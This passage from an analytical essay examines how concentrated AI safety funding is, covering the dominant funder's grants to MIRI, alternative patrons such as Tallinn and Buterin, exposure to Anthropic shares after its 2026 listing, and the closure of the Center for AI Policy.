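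The size of SFF's grants is a bigger obstacle. The average SFF recommendation in 2025 was about $386,000, and the largest, to the AI Futures Project, was $2.0 million. MIRI spent almost four times that largest amount the same year. An organization with a few employees could run on SFF's money, but one the size of MIRI needs several large donors or a patron who gives privately, and it can't apply for a surprise donation.

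Patrons also judge merit for themselves, just as the dominant funder does. Buterin's support for MIRI shows that a rich man found its arguments convincing. A dissenting strategy that appeals to no rich person may be just as sound and would still go unfunded. MIRI's donors were mostly impressed by a research institute, so their 2021 gifts don't show whether they would have paid for a new group to stage protests or draft licensing laws.

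The best version of the defense is that patrons weaken the dominant funder's pressure, whatever the merit of the groups they support, just as a landlord has little power over a tenant who can easily move. This is right about MIRI and FLI, and it explains why the dominant funder could not have stopped them. But by the same reasoning, pressure can be negligible for FLI and severe for a new group with no wealthy patrons.

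SFF could use its applications, including those that never received a speculation grant, to show how far its money extends beyond people it already knows. It could count the applicants whose strategy the dominant funder had declined to support and whose founders knew neither Tallinn nor any recommender, then compare the share of them it funded with the share it funded among better-connected applicants of similar age and size. That comparison would help a prospective dissenter more than the history of MIRI.

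## Whether the alternative patrons are independent

A patron protects a dissenting organization from the dominant funder only if the patron still has money and is willing to give it when the dominant funder refuses. Two donors with shares in the same company could run short at the same time, and both might hesitate to pay for a campaign against that company.

The first danger is that two funders become unable to give in the same period. Suppose each has a probability p of being unable to give during the next two years, and r is the correlation between the two failures. The probability that both fail is p² + r × p × (1 − p). If p is 10%, both fail 1% of the time when the failures are uncorrelated, 5.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% of the time when it is perfect. With perfect correlation, the second funder adds no security.

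### Fortunes in crypto and AI

Cryptocurrency money funded much of the dissent that survived. MIRI suggested that weak crypto prices may have held back its December 2025 appeal, which raised $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million. The evidence for this is thin, because some past donors may have stayed away after MIRI changed its strategy. An anonymous donor closed the gap in January 2026 with a gift of $2.9 million.

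AI valuations are a larger common risk. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading companies were to lose around 80% of their valuation or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed a 10% estimate from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI", though he gives no figures for either.

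A group with $2 million in reserves that spends $5 million a year and receives $4 million a year from patrons would last two years after the dominant funder refused it. If a crash halved what the patrons give, it would last eight months.

A crash would hurt favored and disfavored groups alike, so it is not funder pressure, but it affects how much we can infer from survival. The organizations that broke with the dominant funder in 2023 and 2024 did so during a boom, in which Anthropic's value reached $380 billion in February 2026 and $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing nine months later. Their record doesn't show how their patrons would behave in a slump. A cautious director who expects several donors to fail together also has more reason not to offend any of them.

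One of Chen's commenters replied that funding might be much less useful after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. Tallinn has similarly said of his own investments that his philanthropy is most needed if AI progresses quickly, which is also when his shares are worth most. That is a sensible reason for a worried donor to own AI shares, but it doesn't cover every kind of crash. Chen mentions that the government might shut down Anthropic in favor of a rival's model, which would leave the patrons poorer while AI kept advancing.

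### Shares in Anthropic

Tallinn and Moskovitz were among Anthropic's first investors in 2021, the year seven former OpenAI employees founded it. Bankman-Fried's FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares about a year later. Moskovitz, the dominant funder's main donor, has therefore owned part of the same company as Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, two of the field's best-known patrons.

Bass (2026), a critic who wants Congress to investigate what he calls the "Anthropic Network", put Good Ventures' Anthropic stock at $500 million in early 2025 and at more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, which he said was most of the foundation's portfolio. If he is right, an 80% fall in the stock's value would cost Good Ventures about $6.2 billion, roughly 15 times the funder bulletin's estimate of the dominant funder's AI safety grants in 2025.

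Bass draws the much stronger conclusion that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is "on Anthropic's payroll" because organizations that fund it depend on Anthropic stock. But a foundation that owns shares in a company is separate from that company and can sell the shares. The stake gives Good Ventures a financial reason to want Anthropic to do well, but Bass's figures can't show whether that reason has affected any grant.

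The size of Tallinn's stake is not public. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and said that Moskovitz and FLI have followed similar policies. He argued that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, so declining to invest would have achieved little. The computer scientist Wei Dai declined to invest, partly to avoid signaling approval of Anthropic's plans and partly because he thought owning shares would bias him in the company's favor. Tallinn acknowledged that the worry about signaling had given him pause too, and said he had discussed it with Soares and Yudkowsky of MIRI at about the time he invested.

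Tallinn's record since then is reassuring. The halt that MIRI wants would destroy much of the value of Anthropic's shares, but SFF has supported MIRI, and so did Moskovitz in 2026. A donor trying to protect an investment in Anthropic would be unlikely to fund MIRI.

| Source of money | Main assets | Stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | Mostly Anthropic shares, according to Bass | More than $7.7bn in mid-2026, according to Bass |
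| Tallinn and SFF | Startup shares and cryptocurrency | Since 2021; size not public |
| Buterin | Cryptocurrency | None known |
| Future of Life Institute | Endowment from Buterin's 2021 gift | Not public |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI shares | None known |
| Anthropic's founders and early staff | Anthropic shares | Yes |

Buterin adds the most diversity to this list because the price of ether does not depend directly on how well AI companies do, though investors in a panic often sell ether and AI stocks together.

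### The new donors from Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so little of this money has reached anyone yet. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that the company's accounts already include a non-cash charge linked to its charitable commitments.

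The sums are large but uncertain. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had since fallen closer to $1 trillion. Pollard cites a rough calculation by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Stan reported a similar estimate of about $40 billion from Coefficient Giving's chief executive. Both estimates cover all causes, and many charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share.

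Even a small fraction of Ransohoff's figure would transform AI safety. The funder bulletin forecast that all its grantmakers would give about $1.8 billion in 2026. If they kept giving that much, new donors could supply 40% of the total by adding $1.2 billion a year, which is about 3% of Ransohoff's figure. Stan concluded that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

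#### Selection by the overseen

On the day of the listing, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies. A more detailed version of this worry had circulated among effective altruists earlier in the year. It starts with effective altruists ranking AI among the world's most important problems. Some of them went to work at Anthropic, and their shares made them rich. They now plan to give through advisers and funds that the movement built, and some of the likely recipients evaluate or oversee AI companies.

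On this account, groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's continued operation will do well. They might run tests that inform the company's safety policy or do research that improves its models. PauseAI and perhaps MIRI and FLI will get little funding, because their proposals imply that Anthropic should slow down or stop. This selection can happen without threats or instructions if many donors know the same people and read the same advice.

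Critics of the argument point out that Anthropic's employees do not act as a bloc. Nolan puts their number at more than 5,000, and more than 500 had signed a public statement on pacing AI development by late July 2026. Some may well fund groups their employer dislikes, as some drug company employees give to critics of their industry. But an Anthropic shareholder would find it easier to support a slower pace for every company than a campaign against Anthropic alone. Hiring also narrows the range of views, since people who thought the company should not exist were unlikely to apply.

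Proponents of the argument predict that over the next five years, money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40% of nonprofit AI safety funding, and organizations that recommend binding limits on the most advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole. The second result would be weak evidence by itself. Groups that seek binding limits could lag because donors think they are ineffective, or because the rest of the field is growing unusually fast. It would be better to compare groups that want every company to stop with groups that criticize Anthropic in particular and have similar budgets and staff.

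#### How many new patrons

An optimist could reply that a dissenting organization needs only one patron, and the listing has created many potential ones. If 100 new donors each have a 1% chance of backing a given group, and decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Those odds are far better than when a group could approach only Tallinn, Buterin and a few others.

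The calculation assumes that the donors decide independently. If the same 100 donors follow the advice of ten advisers, and each adviser has a 1% chance of recommending the group, the chance that the group gets funded falls to about 10%. Advisers are scarce, since Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants for a living. Some of the most likely advisers work for the dominant funder, Coefficient Giving, which says its partnerships team already advises more than 20 individuals giving significant amounts to the field.

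The number of new donors matters less than how they choose which groups to fund. An employee who gives directly to a group after reading its work is a possible patron for dissenters. An employee who asks the dominant funder's staff for recommendations adds money to the field but hardly any diversity of judgment, although the staff could recommend groups that Good Ventures has declined to fund.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

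On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". Dan Hendrycks runs the Center, a San Francisco nonprofit that also organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

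The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center, in a separate announcement, also charged that in February the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained true to its vision and had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety.

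The timing makes this a useful test of whether the prospect of funding deters criticism. The Center attacked the likely source of the field's new money just before that money became available. Staff anxious to win gifts from Anthropic's employees could have waited a few months or criticized all the companies together.

It is unknown whether the statement has cost the Center any funding. No donor appears to have publicly withdrawn support in the two and a half weeks since, but that is too short a time to learn much, because most grants run for a year or more and Anthropic's employees mostly can't give yet. The most likely loss is that an employee who would have given to the Center next spring gives elsewhere instead, which would leave no trace.

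The Center's funding is also only partly public. Open Philanthropy gave it general support in 2022 and 2023, but American charities don't have to publish their donors' names, so outsiders can't tell how much of its current income comes from people with Anthropic shares. They therefore can't tell whether the statement took courage or whether the Center was financially independent enough to make it safely.

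The list of signatories suggests that independence helped people sign. Many of the prominent names on *The MisAnthropic Statement* belong to people who don't need AI safety grants, such as the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and several technology founders. Two other signatories, Soares of MIRI and Tegmark of FLI, lead organizations in the field. FLI is funded by an endowment, and MIRI had roughly tripled its reserves in early 2026, so both could risk losing donors. Researchers could learn more by sorting the signatories who work at safety nonprofits by their employers' funders. If almost none of them work for groups that depend on Coefficient Giving or hope for gifts from Anthropic's staff, funder pressure is a plausible reason, though those groups may also employ more people who trust Anthropic.

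However, people without secure incomes also criticized the company openly. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns. Nolan reported that some prominent figures in AI safety had also broken with the company in the months before. If the prospect of Anthropic money were enough to silence the field, there should have been less criticism that autumn than in any other.

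### The new patron's preferences

An organization that leaves one funder may end up conforming to another, and how much it conforms depends on the form of the gift. Buterin could not have taken back his 2021 gift to FLI if he had disliked its open letter two years later. A group that relies on an annual award has to satisfy the donor every year. In that respect, Lightcone is more exposed to Tallinn's opinions than FLI is to Buterin's.

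Tallinn's opinions also differ from the dominant funder's, but they aren't neutral. One critic told him that the AI restrictions he had listed as priorities were too complicated and put little pressure on AI companies, and suggested funding local coalitions that oppose new data centers instead. Tallinn thanked the critic, said that the list was more than a year old and needed an update, and passed the comments to the people drafting the update. He was open to changing his mind, but a group organizing residents against a data center would still have had to persuade him or one of his recommenders to fund it.

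The structure of Anthropic's charitable fund favors policy research over lobbying. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, and the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. At the offer price, 5% is worth about $75 billion. The fund will not use this equity for lobbying or political giving anywhere. This rule stops the company from buying political influence through a charity, but it also rules out paying for the lobbying that ControlAI and FLI do. A think tank that studies AI policy could still apply.

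Small donors are the hardest to please deliberately, because there are so many of them. No single donor to MIRI's December appeal could have changed its strategy by leaving. About 350 people and organizations, 195 of them new donors, gave a total of $1.8 million, about 24% of what MIRI spent in 2025.

### Two funders or one twice as large

In 2026 an adviser to large donors imagined two versions of 2027, one in which Coefficient Giving is twice as big and one in which there are two Coefficient Givings of the present size. The adviser preferred the second, and compared the current situation to monopsony, a market with a single buyer. On this view, funding is concentrated when no other funder could take over as an organization's main supporter if the first one left, which is the case for many grantees of the dominant funder.

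The adviser had sat in strategy meetings where staff asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is first-hand evidence that staff anticipate the funder's reaction, though the meetings may not have concerned AI. A second large funder would give the same staff another place to seek money. It would also limit the damage if one funder collapsed, as FTX did, or made a systematic mistake. Capacity is another reason to want a second funder. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, and the adviser doubted that any large grantmaker could more than double its giving in a year. Much of the new AI wealth would therefore have to wait or go through other grantmakers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* similarly warns that a shortage of grantmakers could delay the spending of new money for years. Its author used to work for Coefficient Giving, which is 80,000 Hours'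 main funder.

The case has weaknesses, and the adviser acknowledged most of them. New funders would probably hire experienced grantmakers away from old ones, and their early grants would be worse. Two funders may both pay for the same project by accident. New funders also increase the risk of the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so a harmful project is more likely to find a backer. Dissenters are more likely to find a patron for the same reason. If any one of ten funders can support a campaign that the other nine dislike, the campaign will sometimes be brilliant and sometimes disastrous. The adviser answered that a handful of professional funders who compare notes run little risk of this. But funders who compare notes too closely begin to act like one funder, and if they all discuss a dissenter, their separate refusals may reflect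 a single judgment.

Dissenting organizations need a second funder with different opinions from the first, as well as different assets. A second Coefficient Giving, staffed by people who trained with the first one's staff, would protect grantees if either went bankrupt, but a campaign to halt AI would have about the same chance of being funded as before.

The dominant funder, Coefficient Giving, said in its 2025 appeal for more funders that it could typically recommend opportunities to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Part of this gap exists because some groups need money from other donors, whatever their merits. A right-of-center policy group, for example, benefits from having recognizably right-of-center donors. The rest comes from projects that Coefficient Giving's staff rate highly but Good Ventures does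 not want to support. Gifts to those projects are so valuable because the outside donors are willing to disagree with Good Ventures.

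## When the dominant funder pays for dissent

Outside donors can pay for work that Good Ventures refuses to fund, but the dominant funder has also paid people who disagree with it. These grants are the most direct evidence that funder pressure is weak, because this evidence doesn't depend on which organizations survived. The best-documented case is MIRI, which got about $14.8 million from the funder between 2016 and 2020. The funder doubted the value of MIRI's research throughout and said so publicly.

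### The grants to MIRI

Before its first grant to MIRI, in 2016, Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent papers and results. It consulted eight outside academics and four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. One program officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. The funder concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its approach had little potential compared with others. Its advisers likened the work to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that unless the reviewers had time for much more discussion, they would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress.

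The funder gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, about a quarter of its annual budget. Staff thought they might be wrong, because few people were qualified to judge the work. They also credited MIRI with an early, detailed description of the problem of giving AI the right values. The funder considered MIRI's unusual pessimism about AI accidents a reason to support it, since the field needed people who looked for ways the standard approaches could fail.

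Disagreement still cost MIRI money. If the funder had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. Staff thought they could justify any figure from zero to that amount, and chose the one that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". They also published their reservations, including a complaint that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and said they were unlikely to keep renewing the grant after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. Publishing such reservations helps other donors, but those who deferred to the funder may have given MIRI less as a result.

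MIRI later received a much larger grant without having to abandon its approach. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the main reason was a leading machine learning researcher's very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. This was part of the research Open Philanthropy had doubted a year earlier. It remained skeptical, but now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement.

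| Year | Amount | Term | The funder's stated view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Strong reservations about the research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Still skeptical, but encouraged by one outside review |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Pros and cons much as before |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Pros and cons much as before |

A committee set the last two amounts by combining its members' judgments, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and its 2020 counterpart. A further Open Philanthropy grant of $150,000, to help programmers move into safety research, brings the total to $14,756,250.

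MIRI (2020) reported that the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 money would together provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its expected budget. The dominant funder was therefore funding most of the budget of a group whose main work it doubted. But the money also made MIRI more dependent on the funder than ever, and MIRI could easily absorb its loss only because of the crypto gifts it received in 2021.

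MIRI's announcement credited $1.46 million of the 2020 grant to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, but he never paid it. Karnofsky (2019), in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, had announced that Delo would give the funder about $5 million a year to distribute. The funder dropped the plan after Delo faced legal charges, and Karnofsky's post now carries a note that Moskovitz and Tuna paid for all the grants involved. The whole 2020 grant therefore counts as the dominant funder's own money.

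The two-year grant would have run out around 2022, and there is no sign of another large one since. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* put Open Philanthropy's total funding for MIRI at over $14.7 million in July 2022, and MIRI listed $15.9 million in April 2026. MIRI's totals include matching funds, which may explain the difference.

Neither side seems to have said publicly why the grants ended. MIRI may not have asked for more, since it still had money from 2020 and 2021 and, as MIRI (2024) explained, had scaled back its research while it rethought its strategy. Or the funder may have turned MIRI down, or let it know that an application would fail. But the grants can hardly have ended as punishment for MIRI's campaign to halt AI development, which MIRI did not announce until January 2024.

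### Grantees who disagree in public

Around the start of 2025, Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at the funder handled AI governance and policy, wrote that the funder had supported "hundreds of people" who had major disagreements with it about basic premises of its work, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all. He added that its grantees often advocate different policies, sometimes nearly opposite ones, and that most guesses he had seen about why it declined a grant were wrong.

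A funder that demanded agreement would not have hundreds of such grantees. But Muehlhauser described only one group of them, people who doubt the risk, and they are the least likely to campaign against AI companies. A funder could support many of these skeptics, and perhaps gain credibility by doing so, while refusing groups that consider its whole approach too timid. "Hundreds of people" may also include students and researchers on small grants, whose opinions matter less to the funder than the strategy of an organization it supports.

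One critic replied that the funder's staff seemed happy to work with people who criticized them, but guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures. The critic also guessed that publicly criticizing Moskovitz could affect whether a grant went through, but gave no example.

Muehlhauser later posted a colleague's "convenience sample" of public criticisms of AI companies by the funder's staff and grantees. Of its 32 links, 29 were to posts on X. The other three were to a forum post on Anthropic's research, a report card on AI companies that several grantees had helped to grade, and an open letter, signed by several grantees, on the right to warn the public about AI risks.

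Another participant questioned two of the names. One was a journalist at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Muehlhauser withdrew that entry and one for a second Future Perfect journalist after his colleague checked again, because the funder had never supported the section. The other was someone at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tried for a time to avoid the funder's money because of conflicts of interest. That entry stayed because the funder had supported the center in 2022.

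Two errors in a list of 32 links barely weaken its main point that grantees can attack AI companies in public. But six of the posts came from Adam Gleave of FAR AI, which Habryka says depended less on the funder than other grantees did, and some of the other entries came from the funder's own staff. The list is also evidence about only one kind of dissent, because someone can attack OpenAI often without questioning how the dominant funder spends its money.

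### Yudkowsky's test

Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, considers all such evidence nearly worthless. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he explained that he had been criticizing the funder in private and wanted to give its defenders a chance to correct him. He believed that two mistaken ideas had determined how it spent its money before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022: that AI as capable as humans was probably 30 or more years away, and that the chance of AI killing everyone was below 10%.

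He based this on two reports by the funder's researchers. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AI would need by comparing it with biological brains and evolution, and gave it even odds of arriving within about 30 years. Joe Carlsmith later put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled the funder's staff telling him in person that the view these reports represented would determine MIRI's chances of a grant.

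He wrote that neither open discussion inside the funder nor invitations for dissenters to give talks would change his mind. He wanted evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought ruin more likely, had decided where substantial sums went, or that the funder had used its reputation to promote their views.

This is a good test of who set the funder's priorities, since debate costs a funder little and grants cost it a lot. MIRI would fail the test despite its $14.8 million, because it could spend the money but did not decide who else received any. The test seems too strict as a measure of funder pressure, because a group that can follow its own strategy on someone else's money is fairly free, even if it has no say over the rest of the budget.

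#### The replies from Oxford

Yudkowsky had also accused effective altruists in Oxford of sharing these beliefs. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, replied the next day that his own forecasts had been wrong but those of his Oxford colleague Toby Ord had held up well. On 22 December Ord published results from a 2017 exercise in which eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute had each given a probability for every possible arrival date of human-level AI. Six of their median dates were within 18 years (2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034 and 2035), and the other two were 2054 and 2079.

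Ord's figures are good evidence against the claim about Oxford. Because the institute had steady grants from the dominant funder, they also show that the funder was supporting people who expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. But they do not meet Yudkowsky's test, because these people received money. Ord's own estimate of the risk from AI was 10%, exactly Yudkowsky's threshold.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, thought Yudkowsky overstated his case but was right about the direction in which the beliefs differed from his. Cotton-Barratt had seen the funder's reports as honest attempts to reason in public, and valued them even where he disagreed. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest but complained that they had not realized how hard it is to form beliefs that "aren't influenced by what plays well with our funders and friends".

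#### The replies from people close to the funder

On LessWrong, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* drew longer answers from people who had worked with the funder or for it. One came from a researcher who had been at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which the funder supported. The researcher agreed that "30 years" and "10%" were fair summaries of the funder's view around 2020, but doubted that they had much effect on technical grants. The researcher had once asked a staff member at the funder for an opinion and got no answer, because the staff member did not want grantees to adjust their beliefs to match. This is rare first-hand evidence of staff trying to prevent this kind of adjustment, and it suggests that they thought the danger was real.

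Another commenter, apparently Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, argued that the funder's average forecast mattered less than the scenarios it planned for. Staff often thought their grants would do the most good if AI came soon. To use invented numbers, if staff see a 15% chance of AI arriving soon, and a grant does ten units of good in that case and one unit otherwise, the early scenario contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units and the late one 0.85. About 64% of the expected benefit then comes from a scenario they consider unlikely. Shlegeris also recalled thinking Carlsmith's paper was silly, and believed that most people working on the funder's AI risk grants had rated the danger higher than Carlsmith did. Redwood depends on the funder, which gives him a reason to be generous to it, although he also wrote that many of the Oxford group's opinions looked worse in hindsight.

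The most authoritative reply came from someone who oversaw the funder's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, almost certainly Karnofsky. In late 2021 he had given even odds of AI transforming the world by 2060, and at least a 10% chance by 2036. He therefore held roughly the belief Yudkowsky described about timing, but not about the danger. He wrote that the top of his range for the probability of ruin was now around 50%, lower than it had been then. He had also published his odds of an AI takeover in August 2022, before ChatGPT.

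Karnofsky's second answer was that good forecasts and good decisions are different things. He had spent a lot of time on what the funder should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He thought the funder would often have done worse by doing what people with shorter timelines wanted, which for many of them was to spend faster on technical research and put less effort into policy. He named no grants that would have gone wrong, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

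Muehlhauser may be a better example of a dissenter with influence over money. He ran MIRI until 2015, and he has written that since 2010 his own reasoning has suggested that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He gave that view less weight after considering other people's opinions. By his own account, the funder's policy grants still went mostly to training people and producing basic knowledge, and seldom to campaigns for particular measures. So a grantmaker who shared much of MIRI's fear did not necessarily fund its strategy.

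#### What Yudkowsky made of the answers

The replies did not persuade him. He compared the funder to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who tells the passengers there is a 10% chance of sinking within the week, while someone else tries to get them into lifeboats. He argued that a funder that thinks disaster unlikely but pays for some papers just in case tends to get papers that do harm. He attributed this partly to who gets funded (selection) and partly to "researchers knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered" (anticipation), but he had no estimate of how much each contributed.

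Yudkowsky's best example was a contest the funder ran in 2023, which paid prizes for challenges to its views on AI. He wrote that all the money went to entries arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. He thought this was predictable, because institutions find it easiest to reward critics who push them further in the direction they already lean. A reader commenting on *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* also took the winners as a sign that the funder was now less worried. One of the organizers replied that the entries had not changed the judges' views much, and that other employees might have picked different winners.

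One contest can't show whether the judges favored one side or received better essays from it. The funder could find out by giving the losing entries to judges who expect AI soon and seeing whether they would have chosen differently. The contest does show that counting the critics a funder has paid is not enough, because the direction of their disagreement also matters.

There was also a dispute over the size of the 2016 grant. A commenter had heard that the funder wanted academics to think it did not take MIRI seriously, and said it had chosen the lowest amount in a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million. The range actually started at zero. The funder did choose the amount partly for the message it would send, but giving nothing would have sent a more negative one.

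### Moskovitz's gift in 2026

Early in 2026, within a few months of Yudkowsky's post, Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* had projected spending of about $8 million in 2026, so the gift could pay for 15 months at that rate. It was larger than any single grant the dominant funder had made to MIRI and equal to about two thirds of their total.

The gift was probably personal. MIRI credited it to Moskovitz by name and did not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. Earlier grants account for nearly all of the $15.9 million that MIRI attributed to Open Philanthropy in April 2026, so that sum cannot include the gift. However, MIRI could have named Moskovitz even if the money came through his foundation. If it did, Good Ventures' tax filing for 2026 should list the grant.

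MIRI's announcement gave no reason for the gift, and Moskovitz does not seem to have published one. Several things had changed since the last grant, any or none of which may have influenced him. MIRI had spent two years on its new strategy using other donors' money. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that argued for halting the development of superintelligence. MIRI then fell well short of its December fundraising target. AI had also advanced a great deal.

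Whatever the donor's reasons, the gift is strong evidence against retaliation. MIRI was campaigning for a halt that would reduce the value of his Anthropic shares, and its co-founder had just accused the institution he funds of letting bad beliefs guide its grants. If a donor who punishes critics would make such a gift one time in 50, and a donor who doesn't would make it one time in ten, the gift would raise the odds that he doesn't punish critics fivefold.

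Moskovitz's support for MIRI in 2026 is weak evidence about how he selects dissenters to fund. A donor who supports dissenters only after they become famous and a donor who supports them from the start would both be fairly likely to give to MIRI in 2026, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether Moskovitz also gives to little-known groups with the same goal.

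The gift's timing also limits what it can explain about the past, since in January 2024 MIRI's leaders could not have counted on $10 million from Moskovitz two years later. Their reserves let them wait, but a group with the same message and only six months of money would have needed another donor by the summer of 2024, more than a year before the book came out.

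## Whether organizations without a wealthy patron could diverge

MIRI's reserves gave it time to find new donors, but the Center for AI Policy had almost no reserves. From 2023 to 2025, it lobbied Congress for binding limits on advanced AI, with no published grant from the dominant funder and no donor rich enough to fund it alone. It closed when its smaller backers stopped giving.

### The Center for AI Policy

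Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center in June 2023. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director and a former product safety litigator, described its work and finances in a May 2025 appeal for donations. By then the Center had ten staff, three of whom had at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill.

The Center had drafted a bill that it wanted Congress to pass. Under the 2025 version, private auditors would have to check the most advanced AI systems for catastrophic risks, and a small government office could block a release if it found the audit inadequate. The bill also covered liability for disasters, reporting of large chip sales and emergency powers. It did not include a pause, so it was milder than what MIRI or PauseAI proposed, though it went well beyond anything Congress was seriously considering. Green-Lowe wrote that congressional staff responded to talk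 of a pause with blank stares and soon ended the meeting, but asked the Center back to discuss mandatory audits.

In under two years the Center held 406 meetings with congressional staff and hosted 20 events. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, none of which passed. It also endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed endorser of one, which would have developed customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at the Center, concluded in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025) that nobody really knew how much difference this work had made.

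The Center needed about $1.6 million a year and spent more than 90% of it on staff. In May 2025 it had about $150,000 in the bank, enough for little more than a month. Green-Lowe saw no sensible way to shrink. Two lobbyists already had to cover 535 members of Congress and some 250 committees, and when the Center had no organizers, congressional offices had asked which part of the public it represented. Unlike a protest group, which can still hold protests without paid staff, a lobbying group can do little without its lobbyists.

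The Center raised money easily in 2024. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that hiring someone took about 80 hours, while raising the money for that person's salary took one. In 2025 the Center's income fell by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had turned it down: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander, and JueYan Zhang, who founded a multi-donor fund called AISTOF.

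The funders that refused the Center make up most of the field. Eight of the grantmakers in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gave money in 2025, and six of them, counting Zhang's fund, had refused. Of the other two, Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research, and SFF had already helped. The refusals may not have been independent, since Green-Lowe wrote that some of the funders who declined had heard from third parties that the Center was not a good use of money.

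The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists one award to the Center, $288,000 in its 2024 round, which was 18% of a year's budget, or a little over two months of spending. SFF had told applicants that it would limit its grants to lobbying groups, and Green-Lowe did not expect any new award to reach him before September. With one month of reserves, the Center could have won a new grant and still closed before the money arrived.

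SFF's later awards suggest that it could not have funded the Center for AI Policy alone. In 2025 it recommended a total of $1.67 million for Encode, the Secure AI Project (which works on state laws), and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Together, those awards were about what the Center for AI Policy needed for one year. One grant of the dominant funder's average size that year, $1.8 million, would have covered the Center's whole budget.

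### Why its donors stopped giving

Tristan Williams had expected to blame funders for opposing advocacy, but reconsidered after talking to people who knew the funding world. Several of them thought the Center's own shortcomings mattered more. It had hired too fast, put people in unsuitable roles, and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. One of them had become less hopeful about passing major legislation within a few years, was not excited about the team, and felt poorly suited to advocacy.

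Co-founder Thomas Larsen left in the spring of 2024. One forum reader guessed that donors had given readily because they knew and trusted Larsen. Green-Lowe agreed that the departure explained much of the collapse, but thought donors had read too much into one person's change of mind. He accepted that the Center would probably fail, but thought it was worth trying because even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe was valuable.

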